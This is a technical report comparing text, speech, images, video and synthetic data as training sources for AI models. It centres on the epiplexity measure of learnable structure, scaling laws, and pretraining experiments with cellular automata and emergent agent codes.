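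The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes between different reasons that knowledge can be tacit. Some knowledge goes unstated only because nobody has needed to state it. Few writers mention that a kettle's handle is cooler than its body, but anyone could, so more writing would supply this kind of missing knowledge.

Even a good description of a bodily skill may not help someone learn it. Polanyi worked out that cyclists stay upright by steering towards the side they are falling to, in a curve whose sharpness, for a given lean, is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off.

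Riding in traffic takes a different kind of knowledge. A cyclist has to judge whether a driver will give way, which depends on local habits that differ between cities and change over time. Collins thinks people acquire this knowledge by living among those who have it. A written guide to local habits could be accurate when it appeared and wrong a few years later.

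## How much learnable structure text, images and video contain

A film of a cyclist shows the lean and steering that a written guide leaves out, but not the reasons the guide gives. Comparing the two as training data requires a measure of how much a model can learn from each. The byte counts in LeCun's argument don't measure this, because they count every bit equally.

### Why noise has so many bits

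Claude Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of information since 1948, is the average number of bits it takes to send an item from a source to someone who knows the source's probabilities:

H(X) = E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

X is the item, P(X) is its probability, and E is an average over everything the source might produce.

Suppose the climber's camera breaks and produces pure static, with each of the three colour values in every pixel chosen at random from 256 levels. At 224 × 224 pixels, the picture takes 1.2 million bits, and no code can shorten it. The Chinchilla formula puts the unpredictable part of text at 1.69 nats per token, or about 2.4 bits, so a 100-token paragraph on why water boils sooner at altitude takes about 240 bits. The static contains nothing to learn, but by Shannon's measure it has about 5,000 times as much information as the paragraph.

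Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data, has the same problem, since a program that prints truly random static has to contain nearly the whole picture. It also assumes unlimited computation. If software generated the static from a secret 128-bit key, a short program containing the key could print the picture, so the picture's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. But a learner without the key would have far too many keys to try, so in practice the picture is as unpredictable as real static.

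Mathematicians have tried to separate structure from noise with a family of measures often called sophistication. *Two Problems for Sophistication* (Bloem et al., 2015) argues that many of these measures are unsound and that it may be impossible to quantify structure objectively.

### Program length and leftover surprise

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give up part of that ambition by making the measure depend on how much computation the learner has. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they look for the one that minimises

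|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here X is a whole dataset, |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the number of bits needed to record the data with the help of the program's predictions. If P* is the best program, then

- the epiplexity is S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of that program
- the time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the length of what the program leaves unpredicted.

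Suppose the climber wants to send the boiling temperatures from the 1,000 travel pages to a friend who already has the altitudes. Sending each temperature separately takes about 5,000 bits. Stating the rule of one degree per 300 metres might take 200 bits and leave half a bit of unexplained variation per page, for a total of 700. A finer rule that also accounts for the weather might take 600 bits and leave 0.3 bits per page, for a total of 900. The simple rule gives the smallest total, so the epiplexity is the 200 bits used to state it, and the time-bounded entropy is the 500 bits of variation it leaves unexplained.

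With 10,000 pages, the finer rule gives the shorter description, at 3,600 bits compared with 5,200, and the epiplexity rises to 600 bits. A regularity counts as structure only if it saves more bits than it takes to state, so larger datasets usually have more epiplexity. More computation usually raises it too, because the learner can use regularities that previously took too much computation to find or apply.

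Static has almost no epiplexity, since the best program assigns every value the same probability. A file that repeats the kettle sentence a million times has almost none either. Finzi and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, static generated from a secret key has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and hardly any epiplexity for a learner with realistic limits. They also prove that high-epiplexity data exists, but the proof guarantees only that, for some data, epiplexity grows with the logarithm of the data's size. The claim that web pages contain a great deal of epiplexity rests on measurement.

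### The area under a loss curve

Nobody can search through every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. They measure how much a network has learned by working out how few bits it would take to transmit its training. Counting the bits in its parameters would overstate the amount, because a huge network trained for five minutes has learned very little.

A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first token using the network's current predictions, which costs as many bits as the loss on that token. Both then train their networks on it and go on to the next. At the end, the receiver has the data and an exact copy of the trained network. If the receiver had owned the trained network from the start, the data alone would have cost less, and the difference is an estimate of the information in the network:

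epiplexity ≈ Σᵢ (loss on token i when the model first sees it − loss of the final model on token i)

On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

Suppose a model trains on five million tokens from a broken thermometer that writes random digits, and an identical model trains on five million tokens of travel diaries. These are invented losses, in bits per token:

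| Stage of training | Random digits | Travel diaries |
|---|---|---|
| First million tokens | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Second million | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Third million | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Fourth million | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Fifth million | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The first model learns only that every token is a digit. Its loss exceeds the final value by 0.1 bits per token for a million tokens, which gives an epiplexity of 100,000 bits. For the diaries, the excess is 1.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 bits per token over the first, second, third and fourth million tokens, which adds up to 2.6 million bits. The time-bounded entropy is 16.5 million bits for the digits and 7.5 million for the diaries. The diaries therefore contain 26 times as much structure, even though the digits contain more information in total.

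This estimate, called prequential coding, is convenient because developers already record loss curves. It isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and the result need not be a bound on anything. Finzi and colleagues therefore also use requential coding, in which a student network learns from data that a teacher network generates, and the number of bits added at each step depends on how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. Requential coding takes 2 to 10 times as long. The prequential estimate is usually several times larger, but in their tests the two methods mostly ranked datasets in the same order.

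### Web pages, chess games and small pictures

Finzi and colleagues used the slower method to compare three kinds of data. The text came from OpenWebText, a reconstruction of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. The chess games came from Lichess. The pictures came from CIFAR-5M, and the researchers converted them to grey and fed them to the model one pixel at a time, 1,024 pixels to a picture. They trained models of up to 160 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens of each, with a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. (One figure caption gives 1 billion tokens, but the main text and the appendix both give 5 billion.)

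Text had the most epiplexity, or learnable structure, followed by chess and then pictures. The pictures had the most information overall, but more than 99% of it was random, mainly the exact shade of each pixel. Even in text, structure was only a tiny fraction of the total information.

A diffusion model generated the images in CIFAR-5M to imitate a much smaller set of photographs, so they aren't raw data in the sense of this report's climber and camera example. They are also tiny and greyscale. The result is better evidence about predicting pixels one by one than about what a camera can record.

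### A trillion tokens of each

To estimate epiplexity at the scale of a large language model, Finzi and colleagues combined the area method with published scaling laws. In these laws, the part of the loss that falls with more data is (D₀/D)^β. Adding up its excess over the final value, from the first token to the last, gives

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

- D is the number of tokens in the dataset.
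- β is the exponent that determines how steeply the loss falls as the model sees more data.
- D₀ is a constant for each kind of data, also measured in tokens. It is the amount of data at which this part of the loss equals one nat.
- S is the epiplexity in nats for a learner with unlimited computation. Multiplying by 1.44 converts it to bits.

For language, β is 0.285 and D₀ is 1.49 billion. With a trillion tokens, S comes to 62 billion nats, or 90 billion bits, which would fill about 11 gigabytes. Applying the formula to all the constants that Finzi and colleagues list gives these figures:

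| A trillion tokens of | β | Epiplexity, billions of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.285 | 90 |
| Images as learned codes, 32 × 32 | 0.560 | 14 |
| Images as learned codes, 16 × 16 | 0.441 | 14 |
| Video as learned codes, 16 frames of 16 × 16 | 0.718 | 7.5 |
| Images as pixels, 32 × 32 | 0.399 | 5.0 |
| Images as pixels, 16 × 16 | 0.820 | 3.1 |
| Images as pixels, 8 × 8 | 0.566 | 1.3 |

Finzi and colleagues made their own estimates for a limit of 10²⁵ operations, roughly what Meta spent on training its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. That limit lowers the figures by at most about 12% and leaves the order unchanged.

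Finzi and colleagues' summary that images have the least epiplexity is true of images that a model reads as pixels. Turning the images into learned codes raises their epiplexity nearly threefold at 32 × 32 and more than fourfold at 16 × 16. Finzi and colleagues think this is because the codes let the model concentrate on larger features. Each code also stands for several pixels, so a trillion codes cover more images than a trillion pixels do. They estimated video only in coded form, and it falls between pixel images and coded images. They attribute its low position to repetition, since one frame is usually much like the last.

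The text figure comes from a different study than the others, and its β is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data in 2024 and got a β of about 0.37. That would reduce the text figure to about 71 billion bits, still five times the figure for coded images.

Video is much more abundant than text, but under the formula its epiplexity grows much more slowly as data is added. Ten times as much text has 5.2 times the epiplexity, while ten times as much video has only 1.9 times. To reach 90 billion bits, a developer would need about 6,700 trillion tokens of video, nearly three times the rough estimate for all of YouTube. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact number, because it is extrapolated from short, low-resolution clips to a collection thousands of times larger than a trillion tokens. But if the formula holds, unlimited computation won't close the gap. Supporters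 of the equal-modality view would have to dispute the formula or find a different encoding or training objective. The improvement from pixels to codes gives them some reason to hope for a better encoding.

### Much to learn and quick to learn

A smaller β means more epiplexity, but also a loss that falls more slowly as data is added. Ten times as much data removes 81% of the data-dependent part of the loss for video and only 48% for text. Text therefore has more structure to learn, and a model runs out of things to learn from video sooner, at least in the form in which these models received it.

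People who call text unusually learnable often confuse these two properties. Suppose a third dataset starts at 3.0 bits per token and reaches a final loss of 1.5, as the travel diaries do, but after only 100,000 tokens. A model learns this dataset much faster. However, the dataset's epiplexity is at most 150,000 bits, compared with 2.6 million for the diaries, because the loss stops falling after the first 100,000 tokens.

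In 2020, Whitney and colleagues proposed surplus description length, which measures nearly the same area as epiplexity. They counted a small area as good because they wanted to know which pretrained features let a model learn a given task with little effort. Finzi and colleagues instead want to know which data a model learns the most structure from. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) points out that epiplexity measures how much structure is available, but not how much effort it takes to learn.

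Supporters of the processed-text view usually argue that text is faster to learn from, because a written explanation spares the reader a search. The epiplexity estimates measure how much there is to learn. The two fit together if the web covers an enormous number of subjects, each fairly quick to learn from a good explanation. But the estimates would also fit a web with fewer subjects that are each slow to learn, and a single loss curve can't show which is the case. The first possibility would help explain why language models keep improving after trillions of tokens, but not why they need so many more words than a child to learn the same things.

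Data can teach a model more when it leaves more for the model to work out. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which a model can work out mechanically from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to predict how the players got there. The second format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After some further training on new tasks, models from both formats solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the model trained on the second format was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This is one experiment with small models, but it suggests that the most fully explained data isn't always the best for training.

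### Whether more structure brings more ability

Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee transfer, since a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the next task. Chess came second in their comparison, but a model trained only on chess games couldn't explain why lentils cook slowly at high altitude. They do expect structure to help on average, because a network may reuse parts of what it has learned. As evidence, they reanalysed ADO, a method that adjusts the mix of training text as a model learns. ADO had produced better test results than ordinary sampling, and they found that it had also raised epiplexity, though its designers weren't aiming for that.

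Su, Potapczynski and colleagues tested the connection more directly in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (August 2026). They trained five models of 124 million parameters, each on 15 billion tokens from a different source: general web pages, Wikipedia, biomedical literature, scientific preprints and computer code. They then gave the models seven tests without further training. The correlation between a source's epiplexity and its model's average score was 0.88. General web pages were highest on both, and preprints and code were lowest.

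With only five sources, that correlation is barely significant. The tests also favour web pages, because they cover topics such as physical common sense, school science and sentence completion, and none involves programming. A model trained only on code would do badly on them however much structure it had learned. Still, the low ranking of preprints counts somewhat against the idea that the most carefully worked-out writing contains the most learnable structure. Perhaps the papers are too difficult for small models to learn much from.

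Su and colleagues also used epiplexity to choose training data. Their method, EpiSelect, fits a scaling law to the loss on each source during training, estimates how much epiplexity another batch from that source would add, and samples more from the sources with the largest expected gain. They tried it on 30 sources of openly licensed text and compared the average accuracy on ten tests:

| Method | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
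|---|---|---|
| Sampling by size of source | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| ADO | 39.4% | 42.8% |
| EpiSelect | 39.5% | 43.3% |

EpiSelect did about as well as ADO with the small model and half a point better with the larger one. The gains are consistent with the theory but small, and even the larger model is much smaller than current systems. EpiSelect also maximises a stand-in for epiplexity, and Su and colleagues haven't proved that this maximises epiplexity itself. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) explains that a stand-in is necessary because neither of the original estimates provides a low-compute signal that a developer could use on every batch.

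In another experiment, Su and colleagues rewarded a copy of GPT-2 for writing synthetic text with high epiplexity and trained a second copy on the result. The second copy's average score on a set of language tests rose by 2.8 points. Synthetic text from an unrewarded GPT-2 raised the average by 2.1 points, so the reward added only 0.7. The method brought essentially no improvement when both networks started from random parameters. The structure in GPT-2's synthetic text therefore seems to have come from its original training on human text.

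### Structure that nobody put there

Epiplexity can't show whether text contains so much learnable structure because people processed it. Web pages and grey pixels differ in who made them, but also in how much one token covers, how many subjects they deal with and how much repetition they contain. Chess records are an intermediate case. People chose every move, but the records contain no names for their plans or reasons for their moves. Much of the records' structure also comes from the rules of the game.

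Structure can arise without human thought. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, yet its network has tens of millions of parameters and encodes strong strategy. Finzi and colleagues argue that computation produced that structure. With unlimited computation, a short program could search every continuation and play perfectly, so there would be little structure to learn. A learner with limited computation needs a much longer program, full of the kind of knowledge found in chess books. The researchers found a similar effect in grids of cells that follow one simple rule.

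The amount of learnable structure in data also doesn't have to match the amount in the process that produced it. A model may need a skill that the writer never used, as with Yudkowsky's list of primes. Finzi and colleagues borrow Sutskever's example of a murder mystery, in which the model has to infer the culprit from the clues, though the author may have chosen the culprit first.

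## Whether human content or the form of text makes the difference

Web pages and film differ in two ways at once. People composed the web pages, and the pages consist of short sequences of clean symbols. Suppose the climber reads the kettle sentence aloud on a windy ridge. At telephone quality, three seconds of sound take up about 24,000 bytes instead of 46, and a second reading would produce different bytes. The recording has the human content of the sentence without its compact form. The temperature log has the compact form without the human content. Researchers can roughly separate the two factors by training models on four kinds of data:

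| | Short sequence of clean symbols | Long, variable recording |
|---|---|---|
| People composed it | Web text, written music | Speech |
| Nobody composed it | Cellular automata, artificial agents' codes | Film of an unattended kettle |

If only human content matters, models should learn a lot from speech and little from automata, and the reverse should be true if only the form of text matters.

### Speech without transcripts

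A speech-only language model learns to continue recordings without transcripts. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, trained more than 50 of these models, with up to 823 million parameters, on 160,000 hours of English recordings, including audiobooks, talks and synthetic readings of simple stories. A separate network, HuBERT, first converted the sound into a sequence of codes from a list of 500.

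They compared the speech models with Pythia, a family of text models, on tests in which a model has to give the better of two options a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%. On each test, the score Q rose with computation C roughly as

Q ∝ C^γ

For grammar, γ was 0.066 for text and 0.021 for speech. Ten times as much computation therefore multiplies a text model's grammar score by 10^0.066, or about 1.16. A speech model needs 10^(0.066/0.021), or about 1,400, times as much computation for the same improvement.

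| Task | Best speech model | 6.9-billion-parameter text model | Increase in computation that speech needs to match a tenfold increase for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one | 61.3% | 80.0% | 1,400-fold |
| Tell a story's ending from that of an unrelated story | 78.0% | 97.5% | 36-fold |
| Tell a sensible ending from an implausible one | 56.7% | 76.2% | 500-fold |

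Cuervo and Marxer summarise this as speech models improving "up to three orders of magnitude more slowly". That figure applies only to a tenfold increase in computation for text. To match a hundredfold increase, a speech model would need nearly two million times as much computation. They also estimate that a speech model needs up to a thousand times the computation of an equally good text model, but this doesn't follow from the exponents, because the multiple depends on how good the model has to be.

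The extrapolation is also uncertain in both directions. Cuervo and Marxer consider it optimistic, partly because scores improve more slowly as they approach their maximum. In *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026), Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues suggest it may be too pessimistic, because Cuervo and Marxer used the same training settings at every scale.

The length of speech sequences explains only part of the gap. Cuervo and Marxer's recordings contain about 19 codes per second, while Ramapuram and colleagues estimate that a second of conversation corresponds to four text tokens. If speech were just text with five times as many tokens, a speech model would need about five times as much computation at every scale, which would shift the scaling curve without flattening it. But long sequences can also hurt performance by limiting context, since these models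 could process only about a dozen spoken sentences at a time.

The gap doesn't come mainly from a lack of discrete symbols either. HuBERT's codes are discrete, and *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) points out that they discard acoustic detail, so Cuervo and Marxer's models already received something cleaner than sound. Ramapuram and colleagues at Apple instead used diffusion to predict continuous measurements of the sound, 80 times per second, and found similar trends. Their largest model had 16 billion parameters and trained on tens of millions of hours of conversation. It produced expressive speech in several languages but couldn't stay coherent for long, even with help from a network that had learned from speech paired with text.

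Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Speech Language Models Fail to Generate Semantically Coherent Outputs?*, changed text into speech step by step to find out which differences matter to a language model. Replacing letters with units of sound did little harm. Longer sequences did more, especially to grammar and meaning. Variation in accent, rhythm and intonation did the most, particularly to word learning. A speech model, unlike a text model, has to learn that thousands of different sounds are the same word.

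### When the speakers talk about other things

Speech models have also been trained on a narrower range of subjects than text models. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025) sorted web text and two large speech collections into 64 subject areas. The web text covered many of them, while the speech was concentrated in a few. A model trained mostly on novels may know little about air pressure, whether the novels were audio or text.

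Cuervo and colleagues tested the effect by making synthetic recordings of 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They trained an existing text model to accept speech, then measured how much its predictions changed when it received a passage as speech instead of text. According to their fitted curves, this mismatch would level off at 0.13 with natural recordings and at 0.04 with the spoken web pages. Covering the right subjects may therefore remove about two thirds of the mismatch that more training can't remove. But the test passages came from the same collection of web pages. A single synthetic voice also read all the spoken pages, so they had less of the variation that Wang and colleagues found so harmful.

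Cuervo and Marxer found that content made a difference even when the form was speech in both cases. Models trained on spoken versions of simple stories were better at choosing story endings than models trained on the same number of tokens from audiobooks. The advantage remained when different voices read the test stories. A language model wrote the training stories, which were short enough for the speech models to process whole. The result shows that clear, complete stories help, but not that a person has to write them.

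Many developers now avoid the problem by starting from a text model. Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, trained such models on sequences that switch between speech and text partway through a sentence. These models improved faster with added computation than speech-only models, even on tests that used only speech. We can infer little from this about the value of written form, because the original text models had also been trained on far more subjects than the recordings cover.

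*Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (Chou, 2026) made a fairer comparison by training speech-only, text-only and mixed models on matched data. Adding text made the generated speech more coherent and closed much of the gap to larger speech-only models. Because the content was similar, this is better evidence that written form itself makes language easier to learn.

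### Pictures of pages

Turning text into pictures keeps the subject matter the same. In 2022, Phillip Rust and colleagues trained a model called PIXEL to fill in hidden patches in images of English text. They compared it with BERT, a text model trained on the same English material. PIXEL did slightly worse in languages that use the Latin alphabet and much better in scripts that neither model had trained on.

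So a model can learn a lot from writing without receiving it as text tokens. But Rust and colleagues rendered the text as clean images, without the variation found in handwriting or speech. PIXEL's success therefore fits Wang and colleagues' finding that variation does more harm than a change of units.

A picture of text can also take fewer tokens than the text itself. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its DeepSeek-OCR system could recover about 97% of a page's text when the page had up to ten text tokens for every image token. The system included a language model already trained on text, so the result doesn't show how well a model can learn language from pictures.

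### Symbols that nobody composed

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change according to one rule. Suppose the rule is that a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Starting from a single 1, the first three rows are

0001000
0010100
0100010

A model given several rows can predict the next one if it infers the rule. The rows have structure but no human subject matter, and a computer can generate any number of them.

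Lee, Han and colleagues make the strongest claim for such data in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026). They trained language models on 164 million tokens from automata, with a new, randomly chosen rule for each sequence, before ordinary training on text. Models of up to 3 billion parameters then reached the same loss on text up to 1.6 times faster. Their final perplexity (the exponential of the loss, roughly the effective number of equally likely options for the next token) was about 4–6% lower in the main experiments. Starting with automata even worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

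Improvements on reasoning tests were smaller. With 32 attempts per problem, a model's success rate on grade-school word problems rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. A gain on a programming test wasn't statistically significant. On a broader collection of tasks, the automata improved results more, from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts.

Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, are less optimistic. They trained small models first on automata, artificial grammars, piano music, protein sequences or random numbers, and then on English, Dutch and Chinese. Grammars, music and one kind of automaton reduced language loss most clearly compared with random initialization. The best first stages let models reach the usual loss with about 60% of the usual tokens, close to the saving Lee and colleagues report.

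But the lower loss didn't reliably improve scores on tests of grammar, reading and knowledge. The better automaton raised the average score by 0.4 points without further training on the tasks and 0.7 points with it, and both estimates are compatible with no effect. A first stage of training on English Wikipedia lowered the loss much more and raised the average by 1.2 and 1.3 points respectively, although the 1.3-point gain is also uncertain.

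Two of the best sources contained some human content. People composed the piano music, even though the models received it as numbers for pitch, loudness and timing. Veitsman and colleagues derived the grammar from sentences in the *Wall Street Journal*, then replaced the words with arbitrary numbers. This removed the subject matter but preserved how journalists arrange nouns and verbs. Protein sequences, which nobody composed, helped only modestly. So did random numbers, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from getting the network's parameters into a better range before it trains on any text.

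The two studies disagree most sharply about whether additional text would work better than automata, which may be because they used different amounts of text in the main stage. Lee and colleagues followed the first stage with between 4 and 98 billion tokens of text or code, so a little more text beforehand added almost nothing new. Veitsman and colleagues used about 350 million tokens, so Wikipedia was a substantial addition. Lee and colleagues also used larger models and more varied rules, and selected automata by how hard their output was to compress. An experiment that varied only the amount of text could test whether that is the difference that matters.

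### Codes invented by artificial agents

Automata have no subject matter, but artificial agents can invent symbols that refer to things. In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained two networks to play a game. One received a photograph and sent a message of up to 15 symbols to the other, which had to pick out the photograph from a large set. Neither network was given any human language. The researchers then trained language models on the messages, followed by 2 million tokens in one of ten languages.

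Training first on 2 million tokens of these codes reduced perplexity by an average of 24.6% compared with training from scratch. The same amount of Spanish text helped less, but with 30 million tokens, Spanish usually worked better. The codes were simple and repetitive, so models probably learned most of what they could from them early. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with their more complicated automata, which helped most at a moderate amount of data.

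Yao and colleagues also compared the agents' codes with human captions as training data. They first trained a model on one or the other, then taught it to caption photographs from 5,000 examples. On three measures of caption quality, the codes improved the model a little over a quarter as much as the human captions did. With 50,000 examples, the codes helped nearly half as much as the captions, but both improvements were smaller.

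The agents' codes were most useful when they resembled human descriptions. Codes generally helped more with language when a program could translate them more accurately into English captions, with a correlation of 0.83 for Hebrew. A standard measure of whether similar messages go with similar pictures had a correlation of only 0.003 with how much the codes helped. The codes weren't wholly independent of people, since the agents saw the photographs through a network trained to classify images.

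### Bursts and rare words

Language models have an important ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. For example, a user might give a model the boiling temperatures at three altitudes and ask for the temperature at a fourth. This ability may depend mainly on how often things appear in the training text and how they cluster.

Stephanie Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022 that this ability comes partly from bursty data, in which an item appears several times close together and then disappears for a long time. Text follows this pattern. An article about La Paz may mention the city twenty times, and the next thousand articles may not mention it at all. Text also has a few very common words and many rare ones.

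Chan and colleagues trained transformers to label a handwritten character that followed a sequence of labeled ones. In bursty sequences, the same kind of character had already appeared several times with its label, so the model learned to find the answer by looking back. It could then use examples in the prompt to label characters it had never trained on. When the sequences weren't bursty, the model tended to store the labels in its parameters and did badly on new characters. Training on a large number of rare characters also encouraged looking back, because storing so many labels is harder.

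With a moderately uneven distribution, similar to that of words, a model could learn both to look back and to remember common characters.

The training sequences contained no explanations for the models to copy. People had drawn the characters, but the researchers changed the models' behaviour by rearranging the same material. Lee and colleagues' automata seem to encourage the same ability, since a model can't memorise a rule that appears in only one sequence. Components that search the prompt for earlier matches were 22 times as numerous in their models trained on automata as in untrained models. This is the best evidence that the form of text produces a general ability.

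Burstiness doesn't explain why text has an advantage over film. Film is also bursty, since a kettle in one frame usually appears in the next hundred. The difference may be that repetition in film makes copying the last frame a good prediction, whereas a writer who mentions La Paz again usually adds something about it. Chan and colleagues didn't test this.

### Moving a text model to other data

Researchers can also test whether training on text teaches a network something that works on other kinds of data. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, took GPT-2 and froze its main layers, so that further training couldn't change them. They trained only the input and output layers and a few small adjustments, about 0.1% of the parameters, on tasks that had nothing to do with English. They then repeated the test with networks that had different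 earlier training. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Earlier training | Classifying small photographs | Evaluating list operations | Classifying protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random parameters) | 61.7 | 34.3 | 9.3 |
| Remembering strings of random bits | 62.6 | 35.4 | 7.8 |
| Text | 68.2 | 38.4 | 12.7 |
| Labelled photographs | 72.5 | 37.4 | 7.5 |

Text prepared the network better than random bits did, so clean symbols alone weren't enough. But the network with random parameters already achieved most of the accuracy, which must come from the architecture and the few parameters that Lu and colleagues trained. The last row doesn't fairly test learning from raw images, because people had labelled the photographs and that network had a slightly different design.

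Lu and colleagues suggest that training on text helped with proteins because protein sequences have something like a grammar. If so, training a network on protein sequences should also prepare it for language, but Veitsman and colleagues found only a modest benefit.

Danielle Rothermel and colleagues challenged the broader claim later in 2021. Lu and colleagues had reported that their frozen network did about as well as networks trained fully on each task. Rothermel and colleagues attributed this result to poorly chosen learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the parameters. With better rates, networks first trained on text matched or beat networks that started from scratch only when all their parameters could change. Training on text gives a useful start on other kinds of data, but the frozen layers aren't a universal engine. Poorly chosen learning rates may also have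 distorted the comparison in the table.

### What would separate the two factors

The experiments suggest that form strongly affects how much computation a model needs to learn a language, while content determines most of what it can learn about the world. Good symbolic data without human content can reduce the training text a model needs by nearly 40% and help it use examples in a prompt, but data generated by an automaton can't teach it that water boils at a lower temperature in La Paz. A speech recording can contain that fact, but current speech-only models need so much computation to learn words and grammar that they have barely begun to learn from what people say.

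Giving content and form separate percentages would be misleading, because useful content and symbols that a model can decode each make the other more valuable. The written form is also partly the result of human processing. Someone who writes down a spoken sentence leaves out the wind noise, the accent and the hesitation, and uses spellings that earlier writers settled on. People who hold the processed-text view can count this as work done for the model, but then their account of processing has to include transcription as well as thought.

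The missing experiment would train identical networks from random parameters on all four kinds of data, with the same subjects and computation. For the human half, developers could use a large collection of web text and a spoken version with many voices and realistic noise. Chou's matched models come closest to this. The scale is feasible, since Cuervo and colleagues' 10 billion tokens of spoken web pages would last about 890,000 hours, more than five times what Cuervo and Marxer used.

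The other half is harder, because someone usually has to decide what the symbols stand for. A sensor that writes "kettle boiling" already uses two human categories. HuBERT suggests a way around this, since it learned its codes from sound without transcripts. Developers could have a network learn codes from unlabelled film of kitchens, mountains and workshops, then train one model on the codes and another on the film itself. If the model trained on codes became nearly as capable as one trained on text about the same subjects, the case that human content makes the difference would be much weaker.

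## Why training on pixels and video has given weaker general abilities

Nobody has run that experiment, but developers have trained models on pixels for years with the methods that worked for text. These models learned to recognise objects, follow movement and complete pictures, but until recently none could take on an unfamiliar task as readily as a language model can.

### Predicting pixels and video codes

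In 2020, Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained Image GPT, a network much like GPT-2, to predict photographs one pixel at a time. They shrank the photographs to 64 × 64 pixels or less and reduced the colours to 512. The network learned a good deal about objects, and a simple classifier that used its internal numbers could sort small photographs into ten categories with 96% accuracy. But training one version took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip, compared with about 70 for a similarly good method designed for images. Someone could also give Image GPT the top half of a photograph and get a plausible bottom half, but couldn't give it a written request, such as to count the cups on a table.

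In 2023, Yutong Bai and colleagues found a way to make requests to a model without words. They trained their Large Vision Model on "visual sentences", which are sequences of related pictures, such as several photographs that each come with a map of how far away everything is. The training data contained 420 billion tokens and no text. A user could show the model a few photographs with their distance maps, followed by a new photograph, and the model would draw the missing map. It had learned to infer a task from examples, as language models do. However, much of the training data was already processed, though not into words, because people or other programs had made its distance maps, outlines and labelled regions.

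In January 2025, Jathushan Rajasegaran and colleagues reported on models of up to 1.1 billion parameters that predicted the next code in images and videos. They trained on more than a trillion visual tokens and fitted a scaling law to the loss, L, as computation, C, increased. OpenAI had fitted the same kind of law to GPT-3:

- video and images: L = 7.32 × C^−0.0378
- text: L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

Ten times as much computation therefore lowers the loss by 8.3% for visual data and 10.5% for text. A 10.5% reduction for visual data would require nearly 19 times as much computation.

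These exponents don't show that models learn less from video. Both laws describe the total loss, which includes detail that no model could predict, such as the exact curl of the steam. Video probably has more of this detail than text. When Henighan and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the unpredictable part for video, they found that the remaining loss fell quickly with scale.

### Training on text and vision from scratch

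Most models that handle both pictures and text begin as language models, so it is hard to tell what they learned from the pictures. Tong and colleagues avoided this problem by training their models on pictures and text together, starting from random parameters. They asked, among other things, how to divide a computation budget between a larger model and more data.

The Chinchilla formula suggests why the answer might differ between text and vision. Its exponents α and β determine how quickly the loss falls with more parameters, N, and more data, D. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations. The lowest loss for a given C comes from choosing

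N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b, where a = β/(α + β) and b = α/(α + β)

The two exponents add up to 1. If extra parameters lower the loss quickly and extra data lowers it slowly, b is large, and most additional computation should go into more data.

Tong and colleagues trained models of many sizes at several fixed amounts of computation and used the best ones to estimate how model size and data should grow with computation. For language, the best model size grew as computation to the power 0.47 and the best amount of data as computation to the power 0.53, close to the even split in the Chinchilla study. For vision, the exponents were 0.37 and 0.63. With ten times as much computation, the best amount of data therefore rises 3.4-fold for text and 4.3-fold for images.

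The difference is much larger in a single model that has to learn both, because the same model size applies to both. Combining the two relations gives D ∝ N^(b/a). The exponent b/a is about 1.13 for language and 1.70 for vision, so the ratio of visual data to text that the model needs grows as N^0.57. Scaling the model from one billion parameters to 100 billion multiplies that ratio by 100^0.57, or about 14, and scaling it from one billion to a trillion multiplies it by 1,000^0.57, or about 51.

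If the best amounts of text and visual data were equal at one billion parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need 51 visual tokens for every text token. But if separate text and vision models were trained with equal compute, the ratio of visual to text data would grow only as compute to the power 0.10, so a millionfold increase in compute would raise it fourfold. The 51-fold figure is also sensitive to small errors in the exponents. It would fall to about 13 if the exponent for how optimal visual data grows with compute were 0.60 instead of 0.63.

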